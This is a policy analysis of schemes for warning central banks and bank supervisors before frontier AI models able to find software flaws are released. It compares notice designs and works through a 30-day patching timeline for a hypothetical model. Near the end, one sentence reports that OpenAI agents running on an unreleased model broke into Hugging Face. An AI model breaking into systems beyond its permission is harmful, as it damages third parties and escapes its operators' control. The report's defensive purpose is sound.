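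Government AI institutes also test models before release. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the US standards agency NIST was to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require NIST to publish its results. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar voluntary arrangements, and in late 2024 the US and British institutes jointly tested a version of Claude before its release. They published their findings after the release, too late to help a supervisor prepare. No published rule requires either institute to alert a financial authority.

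### A release the government reversed

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the podcast ChinaTalk, the department sent Anthropic a private letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and the company took the models offline that day. Americans could in theory have kept using them, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* explains that Anthropic could not quickly separate American users from foreign ones, and that some of the employees who maintained the models were foreign nationals. The government lifted the restriction on 1 July.

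Accounts of what led to the order differ. ChinaTalk points to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and to worry about a jailbreak. The Council on Foreign Relations reports one claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, and another that the order was part of a wider quarrel between the company and the administration. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the letter "standardless".

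Shortly before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI agreed to a government request to start with a small group of partners. The limited release began on 26 June, and OpenAI got approval for a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Any bank that was using Mythos 5 to search its software on 12 June lost the tool overnight. Bank supervisors therefore need warning when a government plans to withdraw a model, as well as when a developer plans to release one.

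### What the main parties want

Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers at the end of August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). He called on governments to support "safe and responsible model release" as a priority. The FSB said it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", but in its press release it gave no details and did not ask developers to notify central banks.

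His next letter, published on 12 October, introduced the final sound practices for financial firms. The FSB said the safe adoption of AI would remain an important part of its agenda in 2027 (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*). This aim is narrower than safe release because adoption is about how banks use AI. Martin reports that the FSB is also studying how financial firms can use frontier models for defence. The FSB has not announced a scheme for early notice of model releases.

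In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described a more ambitious plan that Treasury Secretary Bessent helped develop. A new body, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), would vet AI models and report to the SEC. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, which regulates brokers under the SEC's supervision. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar proposal that week, in which independent technical experts would review models and the industry would pay for their salaries and computing power.

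Industry funding is a good way to address the shortage of experts in government, but a watchdog that depends on a few large developers for its budget may hesitate to offend them. Reporting to the SEC would only partly help banks. The SEC is a financial authority, but it oversees securities markets, so somebody would still have to tell the supervisors responsible for payments and deposits. Trump had not reviewed the plan by 20 July. The three serious bills in Congress in early December would instead put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department.

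Banks have pressed for protection more than for any particular notification procedure. Their associations, the IIF and GFMA, asked the FSB for a clearer role for developers and standard disclosures to customers. These would help banks whether or not central banks were told about a model before its release. Bessent's plan, partly meant to satisfy Wall Street, would have let banks and AI companies set safety standards together. Small and foreign banks would have reason to ask who represented them.

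Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the government to have more than a right to be told. Rozenshtein reports that in June Amodei argued that it should be able to block a model if outside assessment found "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. It also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. An evaluator inside Anthropic could learn of a dangerous ability long before release, but bank supervisors would benefit only if the evaluator's agency told them.

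Opponents of licensing object for different reasons. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", and in July he had complained that America was "tying itself in knots" while China caught up. OpenAI went along with the limited launch of GPT-5.6 but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but objects that the present system is secret and has no limits set by Congress. A president could therefore hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's, perhaps one in which he or his family has invested. The Center wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

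Telling a central bank about a model is a much smaller step than asking its permission, but developers have reason to doubt that notice will stay separate from permission. The Commerce Department intervened ten days after an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. A notice scheme should state that recipients cannot delay a release and that their silence is not approval.

### Four ways to give notice

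A developer could write to each central bank, go through a government AI institute, brief the FSB, or warn financial firms through an information-sharing centre such as FS-ISAC.

| Design | Speed | Secrecy | Equal treatment | Expertise | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct notice to each central bank | Same day | Moderate: many recipients under different secrecy laws | Good if all hear at once | Weak at most central banks | Voluntary; no general duty to send it |
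| Government AI institute | Days, if it forwards the warning | Strong: few people, with access agreements | Poor: favours the institute's own country | Strong on models, weaker on banks | Voluntary agreements; no known duty to forward |
| One FSB briefing | Probably weeks | Weak: rival states attend | Good among members | Uneven | Non-binding charter |
| FS-ISAC | Hours | Weak: thousands of firms | Members only | Strong on defence, weaker on models | Membership rules; US legal protections lapse on 11 December unless renewed |

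Notifying financial authorities directly is simple, but a central bank that receives an alarming warning may not know whether to believe it. An institute that has tested the model can tell the bank whether the warning is credible. But Britain's institute had no part in the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, and most countries have no institute with comparable access.

An FSB briefing lets members ask questions and hear the same answers. But news of Anthropic's planned briefing came almost six weeks after it announced Mythos, which would be too late for a 30-day warning. FS-ISAC can reach the staff who would act on a warning, but telling thousands of firms about an unreleased model is close to publishing it, so FS-ISAC suits warnings that come with a fix firms can install.

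The best arrangement would combine parts of these. The FSB would keep a list of duty officers at its members' central banks and supervisors, which fits its coordinating role and needs no treaty. The developer would send all the officers the same one-paragraph warning at the same time, and an institute would check the claim and tell them within days whether it was sound. Banks would hear first from their supervisors, then through FS-ISAC once repairs were available. The FSB could also use its regional groups to pass the warning to about 70 jurisdictions outside its membership.

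### What could banks finish in 30 days?

Suppose Larkfield plans to put a model called Heron 6 on general sale on Wednesday 31 March 2027. In tests that began on 8 February, Heron found 30 serious flaws in software that banks use. One is in the file-transfer program that 201 banks use. On Monday 1 March, Larkfield sends the technical details to the software makers and a one-paragraph notice to supervisors.

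How fast banks can act depends partly on how fast they install software patches. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days from a patch's release to fix half of the flaws that attackers were already known to be using. About 8% remained unfixed after a year. Those figures cover all industries, and a large bank should do better. The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, gives firms a month to install critical patches on the systems it covers.

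The timeline below assumes that the maker of the file-transfer program needs two weeks to write a repair, which is quick.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | Larkfield notifies supervisors and software makers |
| 5 March | 4 | An institute confirms the main test result; supervisors call the largest banks |
| 15 March | 14 | The maker issues its repair, and banks start testing it |
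| 23 March | 22 | A supervisor as fast as Canada's was after Mythos writes to its banks |
| 29 March | 28 | A bank that needs two weeks to install the repair finishes |
| **31 March** | **30** | **Heron 6 goes on sale** |
| 8 April | 38 | Authorities as fast as Britain's were after Mythos publish a joint statement |
| 15 April | 45 | The one-month limit in PCI DSS expires |
| 9 May | 69 | At the pace Verizon found, organisations have fixed half of such flaws |

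A bank could therefore meet the card industry's standard and still be exposed for 15 days after the release. If the maker took the full 90 days that Google's Project Zero normally allows, the repair would arrive on 30 May, two months after Heron went on sale. At Verizon's pace, it would take until 24 July to repair half the installations.

Supervisors and banks could still do a lot by 31 March without knowing the details of any flaw. Supervisors could find out which banks run old systems that nobody repairs any more, postpone routine examinations to free up security staff, and agree whom to call at night. Banks could take the most exposed programs off the internet, restrict who can reach the others, watch them more closely, and arrange extra staff for the days after release.

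Firms could also check their backups. Bailey's August letter asked them to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines. In a month, a bank might rehearse this for one payment system, but not for everything it runs. Martin describes a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite data across financial infrastructure and restoring the systems takes years.

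Replacing an old payment system would also take far longer than a month. According to Wealth Professional, Bailey warned that faster patching could cause disruption if banks' testing could not keep up. A supervisor may do more good by telling banks which five repairs to install first than by demanding all 30 at once.

The US Treasury already runs a programme that could help with this. The June order created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that finds and checks software flaws and coordinates repairs, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises for it were overblown but saw value in helping organisations choose what to fix first. Banks may hesitate to contribute because reporting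 flaws to Gold Eagle could expose them to regulators or lawsuits, a lawyer warns in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026).

A warning helps only if the bank acts on it properly. In March 2017 the US government warned of a flaw in widely used web software. The credit-reporting company Equifax told its staff to install the patch within 48 hours, but they missed a vulnerable system. Attackers got in two months later and stole data on about 147 million people. Supervisors should ask banks to confirm that they have installed an urgent patch and to explain how they checked.

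The notice would also let supervisors talk to Larkfield while it can still change its plans. If one important repair is due on 7 April, they can ask Larkfield to wait a week, or to make Heron refuse to work on that program until then. Larkfield could decline, but a week's delay might harm it less than being blamed for an attack.

### Would early notice do harm?

Information given to authorities before a model's release could leak. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 1 December 2026) reports that US bank regulators faced questions in Congress after a breach of a system at the Treasury, the department in charge of Gold Eagle. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

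The risk of a leak is one more reason to send supervisors a paragraph about the model instead of the model itself or a list of its flaws. If a paragraph about Heron 6 leaked, it would mostly hurt Larkfield, because competitors and traders would learn the model's release date.

A notice period need not delay a release if it runs while the developer finishes its own tests. Larkfield had known since 8 February that Heron could find serious flaws, so writing to supervisors on 1 March would not delay the release. A fixed wait would do more harm when a developer finishes a model quickly, and it would keep the model from banks that want to use it for defence. Developers should be free to give less than 30 days' notice if they explain why, particularly for an update that fixes a dangerous fault in a safeguard.

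A bank that picks a model because its competitors use it may take a government test as proof that the model is safe. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) predicted that banks could soon treat the US checkpoint as a seal of inspection. But the NSA's test measures hacking ability, so a model that scores low on it may still block 120,000 customers' payments. Banks also cannot check what the test covered, because it is classified. Every notice should therefore list what nobody has tested, and supervisors should tell banks that they still need to do their own checks.

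Any national scheme is limited because models are also released abroad. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American models, and no American order obliges Moonshot to warn the Fed. The United States has proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026), but the proposal does not cover new models.

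Even so, notice from the leading developers would help banks prepare for models from elsewhere. If Anthropic's Jack Clark was right that Chinese open models would match Mythos within a year and a half, a warning about the first model with a new ability also gives early notice of later models that will have it. Banks given 30 days to prepare for Heron 6 would have perhaps a year to prepare for a comparable model that anyone can download.

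The hardest case is a model that the developer uses only inside the company. The order's 30 days count back from a planned release to partners, so the period never starts if Larkfield never plans one. Such a model can still harm outsiders. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model.

A better rule would require Larkfield to notify supervisors once its tests showed that a model could break into banking software, whether or not it meant to sell the model. For Heron 6, a notice on 8 February would have given banks 51 days instead of 30. Developers might respond by testing less, so the rule would also have to require a test before a company uses a new model widely internally. Supervisors would get some warnings about models that never reach the market, but they would still learn from those warnings what attackers may soon be able to do.
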